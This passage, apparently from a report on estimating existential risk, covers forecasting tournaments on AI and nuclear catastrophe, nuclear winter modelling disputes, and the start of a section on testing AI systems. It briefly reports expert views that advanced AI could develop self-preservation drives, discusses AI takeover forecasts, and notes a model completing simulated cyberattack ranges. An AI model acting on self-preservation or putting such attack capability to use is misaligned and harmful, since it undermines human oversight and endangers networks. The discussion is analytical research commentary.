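| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that exactly one of the five is correct and has no idea which, but one person's answer accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all reading the same evidence with some random error, but it is sensitive to extremely low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. Williams and colleagues used the median because it is simple and extreme answers hardly affect it. In their earlier work, the median never gave the highest or lowest result of the methods they compared.

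None of these is correct for every purpose, and here the choice changes the answer by a factor of eight. A reader who sees only "median 1%" cannot tell that two of the five experts said 10% or more. Publishing every answer avoids this problem.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to apply these ideas to existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Most superforecasters earned the title in forecasting contests that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the numbers as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, which looks like a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear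 questions.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written before settling their answers. The organisers paid for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In theory, someone who can't guess how others will err does best by working out the true answer. Reciprocal scoring has worked on questions with plenty of evidence, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. When evidence is scarce, it may reward knowing what other people think rather than working out the true answer.

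The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts gave higher probabilities in every row, by a factor of two for a nuclear catastrophe and about eight for extinction from AI. Both groups also thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. For AI, the experts' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, while for nuclear weapons it is only 7%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is large. The experts' nuclear figures are less reliable than they look, because only 12 nuclear specialists answered.

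Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

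The tournament's organisers wrote that "few minds were changed" by months of argument, even among the most active participants. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) describes a follow-up in which the institute had people who were worried about AI work through their differences with sceptics. Much of the disagreement came from their general views of the world, such as how quickly it could change. RAND's specialists could at least check each other's arithmetic about bombs and factories, but two people can read the same evidence about AI for months and still disagree about what it means. At least one of the two groups must be badly wrong, but readers can't tell which from the tournament.

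### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
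| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the AI questions, the average was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. Superforecasters were more accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Some of their success with AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology rather than greater knowledge.

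Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were still less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median was still no more accurate than the rule that extended current trends.

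Later forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated results on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

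Some forecasters outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this figure to 75% after getting more data.

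### Does accuracy now say anything about 2100?

The institute tested whether accurate forecasters held different views of 2100 from inaccurate ones, which would help readers decide whom to believe. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known answers and compared the groups' forecasts of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction as much as the least accurate.

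Thirty-eight questions is a small test, but a longer one of the same kind might not help much, because errors about rare events have little effect on ordinary scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and no catastrophe occurs. The first person's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is nearly zero. If both had also forecast an election, and one gave the winner a 60% chance and the other 70%, their scores on that question would differ by 0.07, or 700 times as much.

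Narayanan and Kapoor take this further by imagining two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates every rare danger. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

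Hickman replies that a record on AI questions is still informative, because someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably understands it poorly. This seems right for the part of the forecast about when very capable systems will arrive. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% in 2022 by assuming a 20% chance of such systems in time to matter and a 1.9% chance that they would then cause extinction. If the first figure should have been 80%, the total rises to about 1.5%, still only half the experts' median. The rest of the gap is about what the systems would do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

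The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What nuclear specialists think

Williams and colleagues surveyed nine times as many nuclear specialists as took part in the tournament. They asked participants for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

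| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median is about 0.25% a year if spread evenly over the period, a quarter of Hellman's estimate for a major nuclear war. Earlier panels were more pessimistic. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80% chance of no attack. Few of the experts in the 2024 survey came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where people might see the main dangers differently.

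Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change each forecast. For example, an expert might put the overall risk at 5%, see a 25% chance that China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and say that an invasion would multiply the risk by 2.3, to 11.5%. For the overall risk to be 5%, the risk without an invasion must be (5% − 0.25 × 11.5%) / 0.75, or about 2.8%. If China has not invaded by 2030, this expert should nearly halve the estimate. Such answers can be checked for consistency, and a third of participants gave at least one set that could not all be true, for instance by saying that an event would lower the risk and that its absence would lower it too.

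The Carnegie workshops investigated the source of the disagreement. Their 36 participants considered crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China that each began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each step of escalation, from 100 further deaths, through a nuclear alert and the first use of a nuclear weapon, to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, the lowest and highest estimates for the last step differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimates implied an all-out nuclear war after 11 seconds, and another's implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

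Part of this spread comes from multiplying five probabilities together. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance ends up at 1 in 100,000, and someone who gives each step 1% ends up at 1 in 10 billion. Below some point the differences mean nothing, since all such answers amount to "never". But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, each was 70% to 75% sure that an all-out war would follow one particular route of escalation, yet for every crisis the group chose at least five different routes. Nuclear experts were no more or less worried than the other participants, so picking better-qualified people would not have resolved the disagreement.

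### What AI specialists think

For AI, the first difficulty is deciding who counts as an expert. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field looked for the beliefs behind people's estimates of this probability, but did not ask for the estimates themselves. The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

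People in the first group knew less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help systems with very different goals achieve them. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which overstates respondents' ignorance. Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments, but it is equally possible that people who are already worried seek them out. The link is weak in any case. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

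Field's main result was that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. A person can consistently hold both, so the 77% shouldn't be read as the share who think the risk is high. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and they may well have been unusually interested in the subject. Reading short articles about AI risk hardly changed their opinions.

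The largest changes of mind have been about dates. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident in them.

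On 10 November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

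A good forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go, so moving the dates later in December and earlier in November is not a fault in itself. The size of the moves is a bigger problem for anyone who used the older dates, because an estimate of catastrophe by 2035 depends heavily on whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2034. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks much of the change corrects an earlier failure to believe what the companies were saying. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. The November figures are dates for capabilities, so deriving a probability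 of extinction from them takes a separate argument.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, but as recently as July 2025 *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found the best models clearly behind. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected the models to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, the firm that organises superforecasters, complained that the institute's summary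 of the results had lost their nuance. By July 2026 the institute was reporting that AI had caught up, which made Cowen's estimate much closer than Silver's.

The comparison comes from ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasts about real events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came closest, but a program that copied the price would have done as well as either. Matching the superforecasters on these questions therefore depends partly on knowing when to keep the market price. Forecasters have no reliable market price for human extinction.

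*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software for searching and for combining answers improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. In a contest in autumn 2025, 86% of the winning systems combined several forecasts. The tournament's median forecast likewise beat those of most of its members. A researcher could use such systems to ask the same question in a hundred different wordings and see how much the answer changes, which would be too repetitive for a human panel. But the systems' answers about 2100 are not independent evidence, because they learn from what people have written, including the published medians.

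### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third is to rely on personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record, but no record can show skill at this kind of question.

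Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. In their view, a sceptic does not have to accept a forecaster's estimate of 3% as a reason. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. They would still use forecasts of milestones, such as economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

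Some replies to critics of these estimates misread the criticism. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the critics of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, but they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular estimates have too little basis.

Hickman replies, more convincingly, that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is making a forecast, and that words such as "negligible" only make it vaguer. Numbers also let people say what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down the US power grid, which they consider 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already imply a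 risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's starting figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely".

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the sharpest objection in a comment. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and it says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that restrictions would increase it, or why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. That is a defensible principle for a government, but it doesn't make low estimates any better supported than high ones. They also wrote that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters' rather than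 the AI experts'. That is harder to maintain now that the superforecasters have done worse on AI.

Forecasts may be more useful for comparing policies than for measuring the total risk. In the nuclear survey, experts put the risk five times as high as superforecasters did, yet the two groups nearly agreed on how much it would be reduced by a package of six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis. The median expert estimated a 50% reduction, and the median superforecaster 42%. Nobody can check those figures either. The Carnegie team told participants which step of the ladder mattered most according to their own numbers, but participants often struggled to suggest a way to make that step less likely. Most recommended what they would probably have recommended before the exercise.

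## Modelling the consequences: the case of nuclear winter

A forecast that nuclear war is 1% likely does not show how many people the war would kill. Blast, fire and fallout would kill people in and around the targets. Soot from the fires could also cause a nuclear winter, which could starve people in countries that took no part. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so researchers calculate its effects in a series of steps, each using the result of the one before.

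| Link | What people have measured | What they borrow from similar events | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | Rough sizes of arsenals | Very little | How many weapons each side fires, and at what |
| Fuel that burns | Contents of some buildings | Wartime city fires | Fuel in other cities, and whether a firestorm forms |
| Soot produced | Soot from test fires and wildfires | Burning rubbish and oil spills | Soot from a whole city |
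| Height of the soot | Wildfire smoke, by satellite | Australian fires of 2019–20 | That city smoke behaves in a similar way |
| Cooling | How particles block sunlight | Volcanic eruptions | Size, shape and make-up of the particles |
| Harvest loss | Crop growth in ordinary weather | Unusually cold years | How crops respond to sudden, lasting cold |
| Deaths | Food stocks and human needs | Past famines | Trade, rationing and hoarding |

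### From warheads to soot

The analyst chooses how many weapons to model. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, suggests four scenarios: a single explosion, a regional war with 150 warheads, and wars between major powers with 400 and 2,000. The committee assumed that a country would fire about half of its stockpile, whereas some earlier studies assumed it would fire everything. The choice of targets matters too, because a missile silo in open country has little around it to burn.

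Four numbers then give the amount of soot:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan introduced nuclear winter in a 1983 paper. Its main scenario assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of city centre burned completely, with 100 kg of fuel per square metre, or 1.2 billion tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of city and suburb held 30 kg per square metre, half of which burned, adding 3.45 billion tonnes. With smoke yields of 1.1% for the city centres and 3.4% for the other areas, these fires produced about 130 million tonnes of smoke. Forest fires and long-burning oil and gas fires brought the total to 225 million tonnes. About 70 million tonnes of that was black carbon, the dark soot that absorbs sunlight.

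Later surveys found less fuel, with one from 1991 estimating 14 to 21 kg per square metre in US cities. Toon's group at the University of Colorado now estimates fuel from population, with a baseline of 11 tonnes per resident. At that rate, a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre holds 110 kg per square metre. The method is convenient because most countries have a census, but a study of Washington, DC found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

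How much of the fuel burns depends on the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and consume nearly everything. In a conflagration, a line of fire moves with the wind and leaves more unburned. A 1965 study concluded that a firestorm needs at least 39 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is the study's estimate for Hiroshima alone. Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, had about 156 kg per square metre. In Nagasaki the fire covered only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

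Doubts about firestorms are older than the theory of nuclear winter. The 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, mentions the view that US and Soviet cities have too little fuel for firestorms. It also counts the wartime fire in Tokyo as a firestorm, while the National Academies call it a conflagration. The average US city in the 1991 survey would fail the 1965 fuel test, although a dense centre might pass. Even so, many climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the Academies consider unlikely.

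Toon's group assumes that each kilogram of burned fuel yields 20 grams of soot. The National Academies compare this with measured averages of about 0.5 grams for forest fires and 7.7 grams for burning buildings. Burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill yielded 39 to 53 grams. Twenty grams is high but not absurd, partly because the building figure may be too low for a city. Fires that are short of air tend to make more soot, and The Fire Science Show (2026), a podcast for fire engineers, warned in an episode with the researcher Stephen Welch that small, well-ventilated tests can mislead for this reason.

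### How high the smoke rises

Smoke in the lower atmosphere lasts from days to a few weeks before rain and other processes remove it. In the stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 km up depending on latitude, smoke can last for years because there is no rain. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can carry the soot higher. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke rose from 14 km to 30 km between January and March.

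The National Academies used the same fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. They estimated that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5 million tonnes of smoke, of which 1.1 ± 0.9 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. Their simulation of the ratio gave an average of 28%, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points, while dividing the two central estimates gives 15%. The fires are an imperfect guide to a burning city because only about 2.5% of their smoke was soot. Some nuclear-war simulations assume pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

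### Cooling, hunger and deaths

Climate models agree well on how much sunlight a given amount of soot blocks. In a comparison by the National Academies, up to about five million tonnes, each million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere cut the sunlight reaching the ground by 2.7 watts per square metre, or roughly 1.5%. Beyond that, each extra tonne blocks less because the soot already there has removed some of the light.

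Models differ on how long soot stays in the atmosphere. Five million tonnes would take two to three years to fall to 37% of its starting amount in one model and about eight years in another. After five years, about 14% would remain at the faster rate (taking 2.5 years) and 54% at the slower one. The difference matters for famine because food stores might cover one bad harvest but not five. Volcanic particles take about two years to fall to 37%, but they mostly reflect sunlight, so they don't heat up and rise as soot does.

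There is less evidence about how nuclear winter would affect harvests. Most research on crops and climate concerns gradual warming, and the effects of sudden cooling are not simply the reverse.

The best-known famine estimates come from Xia and colleagues (2022), who used the output of a climate model to simulate crops and fisheries and then worked out how many people each country could feed. The table gives three of their six cases.

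| Soot | War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

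The last column gives the number of people who would starve if international trade stopped and everyone else received just enough food to live on. In the smallest case, crop calories fall by only about 7% on average over the first five years, so the death toll depends heavily on how people share the remaining food. Fewer people would die in countries that kept trading or ate more of the grain they now feed to animals.

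The two larger cases also involve far more weapons than the Academies' scenarios, 500 compared with 150 for a regional war and 4,400 compared with 2,000 for a war between major powers. Even in the worst case, more than a billion people survive. All three cases are global catastrophes, but they would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

### Sagan and the first controversy

The 1983 paper modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons. For a war of several thousand megatons, it predicted that temperatures on land could fall to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan, an astronomer whose television series had made him famous, described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, in October 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. He also concluded that a country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack might ruin its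 own climate, even if the enemy never fired back.

This made the paper part of the argument over President Reagan's military build-up. Ross's history of the dispute, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), recounts that Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller argued that nobody knew enough to say whether a war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that many people had taken an uncertain prediction as fact, and compared the prediction to Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides. The complaint about publicity was fair, but the critics had interests of their own, since the weapons laboratories were gaining from the build-up. Neither side's motives are evidence about the physical questions, such as how high smoke rises.

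Other scientists settled part of the question by redoing the calculation with three-dimensional models that included winds and the warmth of the oceans. The climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider concluded in 1986 that the cold would be more like autumn than winter. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reviewed the official studies that followed his own paper, including one by the US National Research Council. An international study by SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, found very great uncertainty about the smoke from even one large city fire. In Ross's reading, these studies softened the most extreme predictions but still supported the prediction of catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers.

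The 1983 paper therefore overstated the cold, but it was legitimate science. Its inputs were clear enough for a reader to repeat the multiplication more than 40 years later, and other researchers corrected it within three years. Sagan went to the public before anyone could make those corrections, which put his credibility at greater risk than the science.

Sagan took a similar risk in 1991, when he warned that smoke from Kuwait's oil wells, set on fire by Iraqi forces, might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out, and he later listed the prediction among his mistakes. The fires tested whether smoke from scattered oil wells would rise into the stratosphere, but firestorms concentrate far more heat in one place, so the result is weak evidence about them.

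By then most researchers had stopped studying nuclear winter. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

### One war, two answers

In 2007 Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues revived the subject with modern climate models and a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each over cities. In the simulation, five million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere and the world cooled by about 1.25°C for several years. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cause cooling on the scale of the last ice age, despite large cuts in both arsenals. Studies of such a war now use as much as 150 million tonnes of soot, twice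 the amount in the 1983 paper's main scenario, from fewer than half as many weapons. One reason is that researchers assume the weapons hit crowded districts and estimate the fuel from population.

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, studied the same 100-weapon war and found that significant global cooling was very unlikely. The Rutgers and Colorado researchers had started their simulations with the soot already high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated the spread of a fire and the rise of its smoke, then put the result into a climate model. In these simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

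The two groups' soot totals are similar, at up to 3.7 million tonnes for Los Alamos and five million for the other group. But the National Academies point out that Los Alamos assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which is equivalent to a yield of 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. At that yield, 3.7 million tonnes of soot needs only 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. At Toon's yield of 20 grams per kilogram, five million tonnes of soot needs 250 million tonnes of fuel. The Los Alamos fires therefore burned nearly 70 times less fuel, and the soot totals are close only because Los Alamos used an exaggerated soot yield.

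The groups therefore differ mainly in what they assume about fire. Toon's group assumes that a firestorm forms and burns everything in the target area. Los Alamos based its simulated city on a suburb of Atlanta with little fuel, and no firestorm formed. A weaker fire also sends smoke less high, so the groups' disagreement about fuel leads them to disagree about the height of the smoke and its effect on the climate.

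Robock and Toon objected that an American suburb is a poor model for a dense South Asian city. The Los Alamos researchers replied that many buildings in such cities are concrete, which the blast would turn into rubble that does not burn easily. In 2019 they also ran a simulation with 726 kg of fuel per square metre, more than four times Hamburg's figure. This time a firestorm formed, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere.

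Two limits of the simulation make that result less decisive. It covered 40 minutes and ended with most of the fuel still unburned, whereas the Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. According to the National Academies, studies by three other teams show that this heat can raise a plume by several kilometres.

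One of those teams worked at Livermore, Teller's old laboratory. Its 2020 study found almost no effect on the climate if the smoke rose only 2 to 4 km, and larger effects as more intense fires put more smoke into the upper atmosphere. Ross argues that disagreements about nuclear winter have followed the institutions that employ the scientists. That holds for much of the history, but Livermore's result falls between the two sides. It implies that each side would need to show how intense the fires would be and how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

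A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the disputed numbers. Each row starts with 250 million tonnes of burned fuel and uses the Academies' figure for blocked sunlight.

| Soot per kg of fuel | Share reaching the stratosphere | Soot in the stratosphere | Sunlight blocked while it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g (Toon's group) | All | 5 million tonnes | 7% |
| 7.7 g (building fires) | All | 1.9 million tonnes | 3% |
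| 20 g | 28% (Australian wildfires) | 1.4 million tonnes | 2% |
| 7.7 g | 28% | 0.5 million tonnes | 0.8% |

Replacing two assumptions with figures from real fires cuts the effect by a factor of nine, even with the assumed amount of fuel unchanged. The lowest row isn't necessarily the best estimate, since a firestorm may lift its smoke more efficiently than a wildfire does. But a study that reports only the top row leaves out most of the uncertainty.

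### What the National Academies concluded

The 2025 review did not choose between the two groups, so citing it as proof that nuclear winter is real, or that it is a myth, is a misreading. The committee ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling or how many deaths any of its four scenarios would cause. Congress had left radioactive fallout out of the committee's task.

The National Academies review ranked the links in the chain by how well scientists understand them. It judged climate simulation to be relatively robust, but knowledge was much weaker about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The committee noted that governments most need answers about human behaviour, where the uncertainty is greatest. It also warned that uncertainty builds up along the chain, so a precise death toll is suspect.

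The committee asked for maps of the fuel in cities, measurements of smoke from urban fires, and tests of smoke-plume models against real wildfires. It also wanted researchers to try wide ranges of inputs instead of a few fixed scenarios. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the message at the launch was to study the "realm of possible outcomes" and pay less attention to extreme cases.

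Its main recommendation was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run their own models on identical inputs. Climate scientists have long done this for global warming. If every team puts the same five million tonnes of soot into its climate model, any difference in the results must come from the models. Another project can have every team simulate a fire in the same city. The committee did not say which work should come first, but its evidence suggests starting with urban fires, since climate models already give similar results for how much sunlight a given amount of soot blocks.

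No full comparison of this kind has yet settled the dispute over fires. Ross describes an international group of crop modellers studying food shortages after a nuclear war, and a UN panel is due to report in 2027.

### Why the dispute could make progress

Scientists have argued about nuclear winter for more than 40 years, with strong political feelings on both sides. Robock has always been open about his own. When Robock (2025) announced *Earth in Flames*, a book he wrote with Toon, he hoped it would help remind the world of the dangers of keeping nuclear arsenals. Even so, researchers have narrowed the disagreement, partly because the main climate models are public. This allowed researchers at Livermore to put the five million tonnes of soot that Robock and Toon used into a different model and find that it disappeared about three times as fast.

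Rival teams also had a reason to look for each other's mistakes, which helped. Robock and Toon criticised the Los Alamos study in the journal that had published it, and the Los Alamos team answered with new simulations. Ross complains, however, that scientists at the weapons laboratories do not work with their university colleagues, who learn about the laboratories' research from conferences and publications.

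The most important advantage is that researchers can test parts of the chain separately, without a nuclear war. In a talk, Robock (2021) presented similar natural events as tests of the theory, but these events test only some links. Volcanoes test whether particles in the stratosphere cool the ground, and wildfires test whether smoke can lift itself, but neither tests whether Karachi would burn as Hamburg did. Engineers could improve on the wartime evidence by surveying buildings in Karachi and burning samples of what they contain.

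Testing the steps separately also works because both sides accept the same quantity as the link between them, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. People who disagree about how much soot burning cities would send there can still agree on how five million tonnes would affect the climate. Arguments about AI takeover have no such agreed quantity, so the result of testing one step is harder to connect to the next.

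## Testing AI systems and building formal models of AI risk

AI researchers can experiment on the systems that worry them and repeat their experiments when a company releases a new model. Most arguments about extinction, however, concern systems more powerful than any that exist today. The decisive experiment would be to build such a system and see whether humanity survives, but Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) that nobody should run that test without already being confident that the danger is not real. Researchers therefore test existing systems and reason from the results to later ones.

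They call these tests AI evaluations, but the name covers three different measurements.

| Measurement | Question | What a result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system do this? | It could do the same elsewhere if it, or its user, tried | Whether anyone will try, and whether real defences would hold |
| Tendency | Does the system do this unasked? | It will probably do so about as often in similar situations | Whether the habit carries over to high stakes and to later systems |
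| Uplift | How much does the system help people do this? | Similar people using the same system would gain about as much | How many people would try, and what else they would need |

### What a system can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The journalist Kumail Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported the results for a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. In ten attempts at each of two ranges, the model completed the first six times and the second three times. No model had completed the second range before.

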